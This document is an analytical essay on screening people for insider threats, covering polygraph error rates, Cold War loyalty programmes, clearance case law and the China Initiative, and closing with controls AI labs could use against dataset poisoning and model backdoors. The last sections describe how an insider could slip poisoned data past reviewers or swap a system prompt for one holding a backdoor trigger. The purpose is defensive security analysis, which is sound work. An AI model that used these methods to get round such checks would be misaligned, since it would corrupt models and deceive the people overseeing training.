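A polygraph measures heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. A liar's fear of discovery can produce the expected responses, but so can an honest person's fear of not being believed. Lies are harder to detect in screening, because the examiner has no particular incident to ask about and must ask generally whether the person has ever revealed secrets.

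The most influential review of the evidence, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), had as its background the Energy Department's polygraph screening of staff at its nuclear laboratories. The panel considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which it thought was better than real screening was likely to achieve. At that level, if examiners tested one randomly chosen liar and one randomly chosen truthful person, the liar would get the more suspicious score nine times out of ten.

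Examiners still have to decide how suspicious a score must be before someone fails. If they set the threshold to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,606 people fail, of whom 1,598 are innocent, or about 200 for each spy caught. The two remaining spies pass and may attract less suspicion than before.

With a stricter standard for failing people, the examiners flag only 41 employees, of whom 39 are innocent. But 8 of the 10 spies now pass. The results are correct for more than 99.5% of the employees, although passing everybody without a test would be correct for 99.9%.

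At the same error rates, a company with 5,000 employees and one saboteur would flag about 800 innocent people (16%) with the sensitive setting and about 20 (about 0.4%) with the strict one.

| | Chance of catching the guilty person | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 employees, 10 spies, sensitive setting | 80% | 1,598 | 1 in 201 |
| 10,000 employees, 10 spies, strict setting | 20% | 39 | About 1 in 21 |
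| 5,000 employees, 1 saboteur, sensitive setting | 80% | About 800 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 5,000 employees, 1 saboteur, strict setting | 20% | About 20 | About 1 in 100 |

If each flagged employee took a week to investigate, one investigator would need about 16 years to get through the 800. The strict setting would require only 20 weeks, but would probably miss the saboteur. Since 1988 US law has barred most private employers from screening staff by polygraph, so the example is useful mainly for judging other tests. A loyalty questionnaire with the same error rates would produce the same results, and nobody has shown that one would do better.

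Testing people twice has limited benefit. If the errors in the two tests were independent, flagging only those who failed both would reduce the number of innocent people flagged from 800 to about 128, but it would also lower the chance of catching the saboteur from 80% to 64%. In practice, an honest person whose nerves caused one bad chart is likely to produce another, so more than 128 would probably fail twice.

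Spies are also rarer than the panel's example assumes. More than 20 million Americans have held clearances since the Second World War, and about 200 of them, or roughly one in 100,000, are publicly known to have spied. Nobody knows how many others went undetected, but if that were the true rate, the sensitive setting would flag about 20,000 innocent people for every spy it caught.

Background checks have the same problem. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% of known spies had shown behaviour that the adjudicative guidelines treat as a concern, such as heavy drinking or serious debt. If one in five loyal employees had also shown such behaviour, an agency that investigated everyone with a concern of this kind in the panel's imaginary workforce would find 8 spies among about 2,000 innocent people. Herbig and Wiskoff say that these behaviours cannot predict espionage on their own. Such behaviour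 can still be a good reason to keep a particular person away from secrets.

### Deterrence and admissions

Defenders of the polygraph argue that these calculations leave out most of its value, because a test can prevent betrayal without identifying any liars. Some people with something to hide may never apply, and employees who expect another test may be less willing to sell documents. Others confess during the interview. The National Research Council accepted that the polygraph probably has some effect of this kind, even when the threshold is set so that few people fail. The effect depends on people believing that the polygraph works, even if it doesn't.

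There is fairly good evidence that polygraph tests prompt admissions. In "bogus pipeline" experiments, researchers connect people to a fake machine and tell them it can detect their true attitudes. People tend to admit more under these conditions than on an ordinary questionnaire. Agencies also report that applicants disclose drug use and other offences during polygraph interviews. Such admissions may help an agency avoid unreliable staff, but they provide little evidence about espionage. The panel doubted whether past drug use predicts future spying, and it found no agency with clear and stable criteria for judging the answers to screening questions.

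The polygraph has also helped catch at least one important spy. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Russia, did badly on routine tests in late 1995. Investigators then examined his travel and bank deposits, and the FBI arrested him the following year. Herbig lists suspicious polygraph results among the less common ways investigators detected spies. Surveillance and tips made up about three-fifths of the known methods in each period she studied.

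Deterrence is much harder to measure, since nobody can count the people who decided not to spy. Comparing agencies shows little about deterrence, because the CIA tested Ames and the FBI did not test Hanssen, yet both men spied for years. Isolating the test's effect would require many more cases and agencies with otherwise similar staff. The polygraph can also deter capable, honest engineers from applying.

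Defenders of the polygraph also argue that laboratory studies underestimate its accuracy, because volunteers lying about a mock crime have less to fear than a real spy. The National Research Council found neither a convincing theory nor clear evidence for this, and thought the studies were more likely to overestimate accuracy. All 57 of the studies it used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, which are easier to ask about than a whole career. Spies can also train to defeat the test, as Montes did.

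The other reply is that doctors and psychologists also rely on imperfect tests. *A Comparative Analysis of Polygraph with other Screening and Diagnostic Tools* (2003) made this comparison in detail for the Defense Department's polygraph institute. But doctors seldom screen for very rare conditions with a test this weak unless they have a better one for patients who test positive, and no such follow-up test exists for lying. The panel therefore advised agencies that insisted on the polygraph to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for punishment or dismissal. Nicholson's case shows that this can work when investigators have bank and travel records to check.

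Agencies should be just as cautious about a passed test. The panel warned that agencies that trust the polygraph too much might relax other precautions, such as reinvestigations and attention to suspicious behaviour. When Ames passed his test in 1991, the CIA had known about his unexplained money for more than a year.

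## Loyalty programmes and their cost to civil liberties

The clearance system grew partly out of two programmes that tested the loyalty of federal employees, largely by examining their politics and their friends. President Truman started the first in 1947, and President Eisenhower replaced it with a broader one in 1953. Together, the programmes covered more than five million people.

Simply asking people to declare their loyalty had a poor record. In 1778 Congress made its civil and military officers swear an oath. According to *The Federal Loyalty Program* (Rackow, 1961), the oath came to look like a failure because the traitors of the time had sworn it too. Benedict Arnold took it that year and went over to the British two years later.

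### The spies behind the loyalty orders

The Soviet espionage that alarmed Congress was real. The US Army began intercepting Soviet intelligence telegrams in 1943 in a project codenamed Venona. In December 1946 the codebreaker Meredith Gardner read one that revealed spying at Los Alamos, where scientists had built the atomic bomb. Haynes and Klehr (2017), in *Venona*, count 349 people in the United States whom the telegrams link to Soviet intelligence. Some held senior posts. *Secrecy*, a 1997 history by a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, treats it as settled that Alger Hiss at the State Department and Harry Dexter White at the Treasury were guilty.

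Many of these spies belonged to the American Communist Party, so a test of political belief had some basis. But the party had about 75,000 members in 1938 (Storrs, 2015, *McCarthyism and the Second Red Scare*). Even if all 349 spies had been members that year, only about one member in 215 would have been a spy. That rate is much higher than in the general population, but a board that dismissed every member would still have been wrong more than 99% of the time.

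Defectors, confessions and decrypted Soviet telegrams exposed Soviet spies. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet defector, revealed a spy ring in Canada. Elizabeth Bentley, an American who had worked as a Soviet courier, went to the FBI in November 1945. The telegrams led investigators to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos. He confessed in January 1950 and identified his courier. The courier named another spy, who named his own brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.

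Questioning people about their loyalty worked much less well. FBI agents interviewed White in March 1942, more than three years before Bentley came forward. According to testimony in Time's *The White Case Record*, he spent more of the interview denouncing investigations of government employees than providing facts. He kept his job and later became Assistant Secretary. William Weisband, a translator who worked alongside the codebreakers, told the Soviets about Venona in 1948.

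The Army guarded Venona so closely that it apparently did not tell even Truman, according to *Secrecy*. The government also chose not to prosecute some spies, including Theodore Hall, a young Los Alamos physicist, probably because a trial would have revealed how it had found them. Loyalty boards therefore questioned clerks about their friends for years without seeing the best evidence of who had spied.

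By then the party was also a poor place to look for new spies. The FBI had been infiltrating it since 1936, and the Soviets probably noticed and started recruiting elsewhere.

### Truman's order of 1947

Truman was reluctant to start a loyalty programme, but in November 1946 the Republicans won control of Congress, partly by accusing his administration of harbouring Communists. Handler (2026), in *The Administrative Law of McCarthyism*, argues that Congress also wanted to regain influence over a civil service that had grown enormously under the Democrats. One senator warned of "men of leftist thinking" in government, a description that covered many officials who had no ties to the Soviet Union.

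Truman signed *Executive Order 9835* (Truman Library) on 21 March 1947. It required a loyalty investigation of everyone entering a civilian job in the executive branch, and agencies had to send the FBI the names of all their existing staff. Investigators checked the files of the FBI, military intelligence, local police and the House Committee on Un-American Activities, and consulted applicants' schools and former employers. If they found anything "derogatory" about an applicant's loyalty, they had to carry out a full field investigation.

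The order listed six kinds of evidence. Five were acts, such as sabotage, leaking documents or advocating revolution. The sixth was membership in, or "sympathetic association" with, any group that the Attorney General had designated as totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive. Handler describes membership as the broadest and most contested ground for dismissal. The Attorney General designated these groups without giving them a hearing.

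Accused employees could have a lawyer, written notice of the charges and a hearing before a board in their own agency. They had no right to know who had accused them. Often the board did not know either, because the FBI could keep its informants' names secret. Dorothy Bailey lost her job this way and sued, largely without success. A federal appeals court held in 1950 that the president could remove anyone "of whose loyalty he is not completely convinced", without giving a reason. The Supreme Court split evenly, which left that ruling in place.

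A central Loyalty Review Board heard final appeals and at first restrained the agencies. It told them that membership in a listed group did not by itself prove disloyalty, and that employees could favour a different economic system if they did not support unconstitutional means of achieving it. The Board cleared the employee in 181 of the 415 cases it decided from 1948 to 1953, or 44%. Some of its disagreement with the agencies may reflect leniency, but panels that disagree this often are not judging loyalty very accurately.

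*Executive Order 10241* (Truman, 1951) also changed the Board's own standard, making a "reasonable doubt" about someone's loyalty enough for dismissal. The old test had required reasonable grounds to believe the person disloyal. The Board cleared 58% of the employees whose appeals it decided in 1949 and 1950, but only 18% in 1953. The later cases against employees may have been stronger, but the new standard and pressure from Congress probably explain more of the fall. John Service, a diplomat, had passed four loyalty reviews by 1949. He lost his job in 1951 after the Board reviewed him again under the new standard. The Supreme Court overturned the dismissal in 1957 because the State Department had broken its own rules.

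### How many people it removed

Published totals vary because they cover different periods and outcomes. Agency boards processed 13,086 loyalty cases between 1948 and 1953. They cleared 77% of the employees, and 2,162 people resigned before a decision. Handler estimates that the boards finally found only 200 to 300 people disloyal. The Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* gives the more familiar figures of 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations, but these run to 1956 and so include people who left under Eisenhower's broader rules.

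The programme is not known to have exposed any of these people as a spy. Seth Richardson, the Board's first chairman, told a Senate subcommittee in 1950 that the investigations had not uncovered a single case of espionage. The Week's *Removing ‘the enemy within’* reports the same result for the whole programme.

Like the polygraph, the programme may have deterred some spies from applying, and others may have resigned to avoid a hearing. But innocent employees also had good reasons to resign, such as the cost of a lawyer or the wish to keep a youthful friendship out of the newspapers. Some employees were suspected by mistake. Time's *Some Were Disloyal* reported that investigators had confused 44 of the 6,344 employees in an early count of those needing further investigation with someone of the same name.

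The harm also went beyond dismissals. Historians cited by Handler argue that many civil servants who were never investigated stopped arguing for policies that might attract an investigation. An agency loses useful advice when this happens, and nobody can measure how much because its staff never wrote it down.

### Eisenhower's order and the removal of gay employees

Eisenhower had campaigned on a promise of stricter checks. In April 1953 he issued Executive Order 10450, which widened the test from whether a person was loyal to whether they were a "security risk".

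| | Truman, 1947 | Truman, 1951 | Eisenhower, 1953 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Reasonable grounds to believe the person disloyal | Reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty | Whether employing the person is clearly consistent with national security |
| Grounds | Disloyal acts and associations | The same | Also drinking, drug use, crime, mental illness, dishonesty and "sexual perversion" |
| Last appeal | Loyalty Review Board | Loyalty Review Board | The employee's own agency |

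Much of the new list resembles reliability screening, and an agency may have good reason to remove a dishonest clerk. But the administration announced all the departures as one total and at first refused to say how many involved loyalty. Leading Republicans spoke as if all of them did. Rackow reproduces the breakdown that the Civil Service Commission eventually gave reporters for the last seven months of 1953.

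| Information in the person's file | People who were dismissed or resigned |
|---|---|
| Subversive associations | 429 |
| "Sex perversion" | 207 |
| Felonies and misdemeanours | 636 |
| Other | 1,455 |
| Total | 2,727 |

Even the first row overstates the number of disloyal employees, since the Commission could not say how many of the 429 had known about the information or how many had left because of it. The Air Force's chief security officer said he would bet that as many as 95% of the dismissals credited to his service were for ordinary unsuitability. By a later count, 5,912 of 8,008 "security risks" had left for reasons unrelated to loyalty, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program*.

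Hearings on employees' politics could include odd questions. Time's *An Orwellian Glimpse* printed part of a hearing in which a board member asked a woman whether she would report her brother for belonging to a suspect organisation. She said she did not know, but she would certainly report him if he planned sabotage. The government dismissed her after suspending her for nearly a year.

Officials used the phrase "sexual perversion" to remove gay men and lesbians. Alpha History's *Executive Order 10450 on government employees (1953)* explains that officials assumed Communist agents could blackmail or seduce these employees. When a Senate subcommittee looked for examples in 1950, it relied on the case of an Austrian officer before the First World War. The policy also made blackmail easier, because gay employees who expected to be fired if discovered had much more to hide. The historian David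 K. Johnson estimates in *The Lavender Scare* (2004) that as many as 5,000 people lost federal jobs because of their sexuality early in the Cold War. The Civil Service Commission dropped its general ban in 1975, but no president forbade agencies to deny clearances solely because of sexual orientation until 1995.

*Secrecy* defends the government's overall response as restrained. Federal agents had rounded up suspected radicals in mass raids in 1919 and 1920, and nothing similar happened after 1945. The comparison is fair for arrests, but local governments and private employers copied the federal programme, so someone who failed a loyalty test could have trouble finding work anywhere.

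### J. Robert Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos during the war, had mixed with Communists in the 1930s and given money to causes they supported. His wife and brother were former party members. Army security officers opposed his clearance in 1943, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, overruled them because he considered Oppenheimer essential. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over nuclear work after the war, cleared him again in 1947.

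In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance the next month, and a three-member board held a hearing in April and May 1954. The charges included his old associations, his opposition to building a hydrogen bomb, and a false story he told security officers in 1943 about a friend who had sounded him out on passing information to the Soviets.

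The 1954 hearing on J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance had good reason to ask why he had lied to security officers about an approach for secret information, since any clearance system depends on people reporting such approaches truthfully. His views on the hydrogen bomb were not a fair subject for the hearing, because the AEC had appointed him to an advisory committee to give his opinion. If advisers can lose their clearance for unwelcome advice, their successors will be less candid.

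The hearing was also unfair. The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and sent reports of his conversations with his lawyers to the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss. His lead lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had no clearance and could not see some of the evidence. The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The AEC's commissioners agreed by four to one in June, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire, citing his associations and defects in his character.

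Garrison wrote the next year that even an employee who wins such a case is "deeply damaged for a long, long time to come". Oppenheimer never again advised the government on secret matters. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision in December 2022, 55 years after his death, because the AEC had broken its own rules. She added that the evidence of his loyalty had only grown stronger.

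Fuchs and Hall both worked at Los Alamos under Oppenheimer and gave the Soviets information about the bomb. Security officers watched Oppenheimer, whose politics were well known, far more closely than they watched either of them.

### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935 and became one of its leading rocket scientists. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1945 the Army Air Forces gave him a colonel's rank and sent him to Germany to question captured rocket engineers.

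In June 1950 the FBI accused him of having belonged to the Communist Party in the late 1930s, when he attended social gatherings with friends who were members. He denied it but lost his clearance, and with it much of his research. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him for about two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation but kept him from leaving because it feared what he knew. He spent five years under surveillance in California until the government let him leave in 1955, during negotiations over Americans held in China.

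The next year China put him in charge of its new missile research institute. He led the early development of its ballistic missiles and helped prepare its first satellite, launched in 1970. Dan Kimball, who had been a senior Navy official when the case began, said forcing him out was the stupidest thing the United States had ever done.

The loss is hard to measure because China also had Soviet missiles and advisers in the 1950s and would probably have built its own missiles eventually. A congressional committee said in 1999 that it presumed the old spying allegations were true, but it published no proof, and Qian's biographer Iris Chang had found none. If Qian was innocent, the government created the danger it feared by turning a scientist who had worked on American weapons for years into the head of a rival programme. An AI company that dismissed a researcher on suspicion would face the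 same problem, since the researcher would leave with years of technical knowledge and a grievance.

### What the courts allow

The appeals court in Bailey's case had treated a government job as a privilege that the president could withdraw at will. The Supreme Court never fully rejected that view, but it limited how officials could act on it. In *Cole v. Young* (1956), it ruled in favour of a dismissed food and drug inspector, holding that agencies could use their emergency power of dismissal only against people whose jobs affected national security.

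William Greene, the plaintiff in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), was general manager of a company that made equipment for the armed forces. The Navy withdrew his access to classified information because of alleged Communist associations, many of them through his former wife, and he ended up as a draughtsman on about a quarter of his old salary. The Pentagon had relied on statements from secret accusers whom Greene never got to question. The Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised a procedure that could deprive someone of their profession without a chance to confront their accusers. It did not decide whether the Constitution would permit such a procedure if they had clearly authorised it. Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an order that gave contractors' employees a hearing and a limited right to cross-examine witnesses.

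*United States v. Robel* (1967) came closest to deciding whether the state may bar people from jobs because of their beliefs. Eugene Robel, a machinist and open Communist, had worked at a Seattle shipyard for more than ten years, apparently without incident. A 1950 law made it a crime for party members to work in a "defense facility". The Court struck down that part of the law for violating the First Amendment right of association. The ban applied to members whether or not they were active, knew of the party's illegal aims or shared them, and it covered every job in the shipyard, however harmless. Congress could still pass a narrower law to keep would-be saboteurs out of sensitive positions.

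*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) gave the government much more freedom. Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, lost his job after the Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, but the Supreme Court ruled that the board could not review the refusal. It reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about how someone will behave, and that Congress had not authorised an outside body to second-guess the officials who make it. The board normally required an agency to prove its case on the balance of evidence, whereas clearance officials are supposed to refuse whenever they have a real doubt.

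| Case | What the state may not do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| *Greene* (1959) | Take away a contractor employee's clearance on untested accusations without clear authority | Refuse a clearance after a procedure that Congress or the president has authorised |
| *Robel* (1967) | Ban all members of a political group from a whole workplace | Keep likely saboteurs out of sensitive jobs under a narrow law |
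| *Egan* (1988) | Ignore its own procedures for refusing a clearance | Refuse a clearance without the appeals board reviewing the reasons |

After *Egan*, employees could still take some claims to court. In *Webster v. Doe*, decided the same year, the Court let a gay man whom the CIA had dismissed bring constitutional claims. But an employee who suspects a political motive must find evidence of it, which the agency usually holds.

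These cases restrict governments. The First Amendment does not stop a private AI company from asking its staff about their politics, although state laws, notably California's, limit what it can do with the answers. If Congress required every frontier lab to exclude members of some political movement, *Robel* would be a serious obstacle. A law limited to the few people who can alter a model without a second approval would be much easier to defend.

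### The China Initiative

In November 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets for China. Prosecutors also looked for university researchers who had hidden Chinese funding or appointments. Nobody had to take a loyalty test, but critics argued that investigators treated a scientist's connections with China as suspicious in themselves.

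The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so journalists at *MIT Technology Review* built their own database. By December 2021 they had found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. That share somewhat understates the prosecutors' success, because many cases were still open and some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of US courts. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the others involving academics were about incomplete disclosures on grant forms.

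| Defendant | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Xu Yanjun | Chinese intelligence officer | Convicted in 2021 of trying to steal aviation secrets, and sentenced to 20 years |
| Charles Lieber | Harvard chemist | Convicted in 2021 of lying about Chinese funding and of tax offences, and sentenced to time served and home confinement |
| Anming Hu | Engineer at the University of Tennessee | Acquitted by a judge in 2021 after the jury could not agree |
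| Gang Chen | Engineer at MIT | Prosecutors dropped all charges in January 2022 |
| Franklin Tao | Chemist at the University of Kansas | A jury convicted him on four counts in 2022, but a judge threw out three and an appeals court the last, in 2024 |

Xu's conviction supports the main argument for the initiative, that the Chinese state steals technology and recruits people abroad to help. The Justice Department said about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions involved conduct that would benefit China. The initiative's defenders also point out that a funding agency needs to know who else is paying a scientist, and that lying about it is misconduct whatever the scientist's background. Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, had hidden a paid position at a university in Wuhan.

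These are good reasons to investigate theft and false statements, but weaker reasons to organise investigations around one country, because agents who expect to find spies among people with Chinese connections will investigate them more often and find more paperwork errors. Matthew Olsen, the official who reviewed the initiative, ended it in February 2022. He said he had seen no sign that prejudice had driven the department's decisions, but that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception of bias. In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted to revive the initiative, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

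Many scientists lost their jobs without a trial. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, ran its own inquiry into undisclosed foreign ties. *Science* reported in 2023 that the agency had raised concerns about 246 researchers with their universities, and that 103 of them had lost their jobs. Four-fifths of the 246 identified as Asian.

In the summer of 2021, researchers at the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a Chinese-American organisation, surveyed 1,949 scientists at 83 US universities to measure the wider effect. About 51% of those of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12% of the others. This difference is hard to attribute to a general dislike of surveillance among academics.

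In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 Chinese-American faculty members between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. The survey had no comparison group, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Nor does thinking about leaving mean that someone will leave. But even if the true figures were half as high, the China Initiative would have frightened many thousands of scientists to convict a few dozen people.

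### Loyalty tests since 2025

Since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration has asked some federal employees about a different loyalty, to the president and his agenda. In February, the *Washington Post* reported that interviewers had asked candidates for intelligence posts whether the 2020 election was stolen. In May, the government's personnel office introduced essay questions for job applicants, including one about how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. The office later said applicants did not have to answer, and several unions sued to have the question removed.

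The *New York Times* reported in July 2025 that FBI polygraph examiners had asked senior staff whether they had said anything negative about the bureau's director, Kash Patel. Even if the polygraph detected every lie, this question would reveal little about spying, because many honest agents criticise their boss.

The largest change affects job protection. The administration created a category, Schedule Policy/Career, for officials who influence policy, and the final rule took effect in March 2026. The personnel office expected about 50,000 positions to move into the category, whose employees are much easier to dismiss and cannot appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. In its proposal for the rule, quoted by Handler, the administration complained of officials who use their expertise "to advance their personal political preferences". Elected governments need civil servants to carry out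 lawful policies even when they dislike them, and under Trump's order the affected employees need not support him personally or politically. But an employee who thinks a manager has violated that provision now has fewer ways to prove it.

Clearances can serve the same purpose, because *Egan* gives officials so much discretion. In 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented government whistleblowers, including one whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. A federal judge blocked the revocation that December in a preliminary ruling. The judge accepted that courts must defer to individual judgements about security, but found that the government had not made one in Zaid's case.

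## Shared control and tamper-evident records of the training run

Loyalty boards and clearance officials had to predict what people would do with their access. An AI company can avoid much of that guesswork if its systems require a second approval for each change to a model and keep records that would expose anyone who evaded the rule. Most of the technology is old and reliable, but human approvers overlook things, and a finished training run is very hard to check.

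### One dataset's route into a model

Suppose an engineer wants to add 50,000 example conversations to post-training to make a model better at fixing software bugs. In a well-defended pipeline, the dataset would pass through six controls. Banerjee and Aarne recommend versions of most of them, but no lab is publicly known to use them all.

The engineer first records where the examples came from: the web address and date for public text, the model that wrote any synthetic text, and the supplier of anything the company bought. The system also logs every later filter and edit. If someone finds poisoned examples months later, investigators can work out which step introduced them.

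The dataset then goes into write-once storage, where staff can add files but cannot alter or delete them. The system also calculates the file's hash, a short string that can be computed from a file of any size and is 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 version. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with a matching hash. The lab can therefore detect any later change by hashing the file again and comparing the two hashes.

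A hash check fails if an insider can change both the file and the recorded hash, so labs also need digital signatures. A signer uses a private key, ideally locked inside a hardware device, to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key signed this exact file, but not whether the signer read the file or whether a thief was using the key.

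A second employee now reviews the dataset and signs its hash, because if they approved only the file's name, the engineer could get a clean file approved and then substitute a poisoned one. The training cluster should reject any dataset without valid signatures from two people.

Training code needs the same treatment. Engineers sign each change, a colleague approves it, and an automated system builds the program that the cluster will run. The automated build matters because a program can differ from the code that people reviewed. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a Linux machine were taking about half a second too long, and traced the delay to a backdoor in a compression tool called xz. The attacker had spent more than two years becoming a trusted maintainer of the project. Part of the backdoor was hidden in what looked like test data, but one essential piece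 was only in the packaged release, so anyone who built the tool directly from the public source would have avoided the backdoor. RAND lists the case among attacks through software suppliers.

During training, the system saves checkpoints and signs a record of each one. The record contains hashes of the checkpoint, the previous checkpoint, the data and the code. An insider who swapped a checkpoint would have to forge all the later records too. At release, two people approve a particular checkpoint, and the servers check that the hash of the weights they load matches the approved checkpoint's hash. Banerjee and Aarne propose repeating this check while the model is in use. They also warn that an attacker could swap the system prompt for one containing a backdoor's trigger, so a lab should hash the system prompt as well.

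| Control | What it prevents or exposes | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Record of origin | Data from an unknown source | False entries by whoever made the data |
| Write-once storage and hashes | Edits after approval | Poison that was there from the start |
| Second approver | One person adding data alone | Poison the approver doesn't recognise |
| Signed code | Unapproved programs on the cluster | A harmful change that a colleague approved |
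| Signed checkpoints | A model swapped during training | A backdoor learned from approved data |
| Hash check at release | A different model on the servers | A backdoor in the approved model |

### What the standards ask for and what labs report

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 3 is the first designed to stop insiders. It calls for multi-party authorisation of sensitive interactions with the weights, an insider threat programme and frequent checks of computer systems against a known clean version. Level 4 adds hardware protection for monitoring logs and requires all software to meet the third level of SLSA, an industry framework for proving which source code a program came from. At level 5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network and nobody gets unsupervised access. RAND judged that no company could reach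 level 5 at the time.

These levels are about theft, though some of the measures also hinder tampering. Requiring two people to authorise access to the weights makes them harder to replace as well as to copy. It does little to prevent someone from poisoning the dataset, because an engineer can add training examples without accessing the weights.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the labs, wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of its standard, covers integrity as well as theft. Under the draft, companies would keep their most capable models in "weight enclaves", isolated systems that run only tested and signed code. The AI chips would check the signatures, so someone who took over the surrounding computer still could not run an unapproved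 program.

Under the draft, all data from outside the company waits in a separate staging area until automated detectors have screened it. People review what the detectors flag, or a sample of it if there is too much. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and they want labs to record which version screened each dataset so that staff can screen old data again when detectors improve.

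The draft is less specific about data that employees create. It requires two people for sensitive operations but lets each lab decide which operations count, though it emphasizes those involving the protected models and their encryption keys. A lab could therefore comply without requiring a second person to approve a new post-training dataset.

Anthropic has published more detail about its security controls than most companies. In May 2025 it announced more than 100 controls for its most capable models, including two-party authorisation for access to weights. A longer Anthropic report from the same month describes mandatory signatures on code changes in the company's most sensitive repositories, extra reviews for some of those changes, and a build system that verifies signatures using SLSA. The company also said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, which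 is useful to disclose because exceptions weaken an approval rule.

The standard Anthropic was meeting excludes the insiders best placed to corrupt a model. It covers "basic" insider risk, from employees who have no access to systems that process model weights, but not "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone who has such access or can request it. Most engineers who train models are presumably in the second group. Anthropic's controls may still stop some of them, but the company did not promise that.

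OpenAI said in 2024 that access to storage containing its model weights required approval from several people. For years, Google has required review of the software that runs in its data centres. Neither requirement shows whether a single researcher at either company could alter a post-training dataset.

Outsiders may not learn much more from the new laws on AI. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers who sign the EU's code of practice must describe all their security measures to the European AI Office and protect against sabotage by insiders, including AI models. But the paper recommends keeping the part about human insiders confidential, because a published list of controls would help a saboteur plan. Official technical guidance is at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson,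 2026) is a draft analysis of threats and security gaps for the US standards institute NIST, which took comments on it until September 2026.

### How much a second approver helps

If one employee in 1,000 is corrupt, the chance that two approvers picked at random are both corrupt is about one in a million. That figure understates the risk of conspiracy when the author of a dataset is already corrupt, because only one more person has to be, and the chance of that is about one in 1,000.

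Mistakes by honest reviewers are a much bigger weakness than corrupt reviewers. If honest reviewers miss subtle poisoning half the time, a lone saboteur will get it approved in about 50% of attempts, and the chance of a corrupt reviewer raises this only to 50.05%. Vetting that removed every corrupt reviewer would therefore barely change the saboteur's success rate, while better tools that halved the miss rate would cut it to about 25%. Vetting has more effect on how many saboteurs get to try.

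A saboteur can also try more than once, because a bad training example usually looks like an honest mistake. If each attempt has a 50% chance of getting past review, three attempts give an 87.5% chance of at least one success. Labs should keep rejected submissions and look for people whose mistakes follow a pattern. Extra reviewers help too, but reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same things, so a second reviewer is unlikely to halve the risk again.

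Review is also weaker if engineers can choose their own reviewers, because they may pick an accomplice or a friend who approves everything. Random selection within a team of ten is only a little safer if an engineer can withdraw and resubmit a request until an accomplice is selected. NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the people who approve requests, and Thiergart and colleagues adopt this advice.

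Reading a whole dataset is seldom practical. One person would need about 21 working weeks to read all 50,000 conversations at a minute each. A random sample of 500 would take roughly a day. If 250 of the 50,000 were poisoned, the sample would contain at least one poisoned conversation about 92% of the time. If the reviewer recognised each one only half the time, the chance of noticing any would fall to about 71%. That chance would be close to zero for an inductive backdoor, where every example is harmless when read alone.

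### How often reviewers miss things

Studies of code review suggest that reviewers can realistically be expected to miss half of subtle problems, and perhaps more. In 2013 Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. Nobody found all seven, the average was between two and three, and more experienced developers did not necessarily do better. These developers knew they were looking for security flaws, while everyday reviewers are often focused on other things. The same year, Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird found that Microsoft developers gave finding defects as the main reason for code review, but only about one review comment in seven was about a defect.

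Instructions can greatly affect whether reviewers notice a problem. In a study published in 2022, Larissa Braz and colleagues asked 150 developers to review code containing a vulnerability. Telling them to focus on security raised the odds of finding it about eightfold, while also giving them a checklist did not help significantly. A lab could easily tell approvers to assume that a dataset might be hostile, though approvers would probably find it hard to keep assuming this while reviewing hundreds of harmless datasets.

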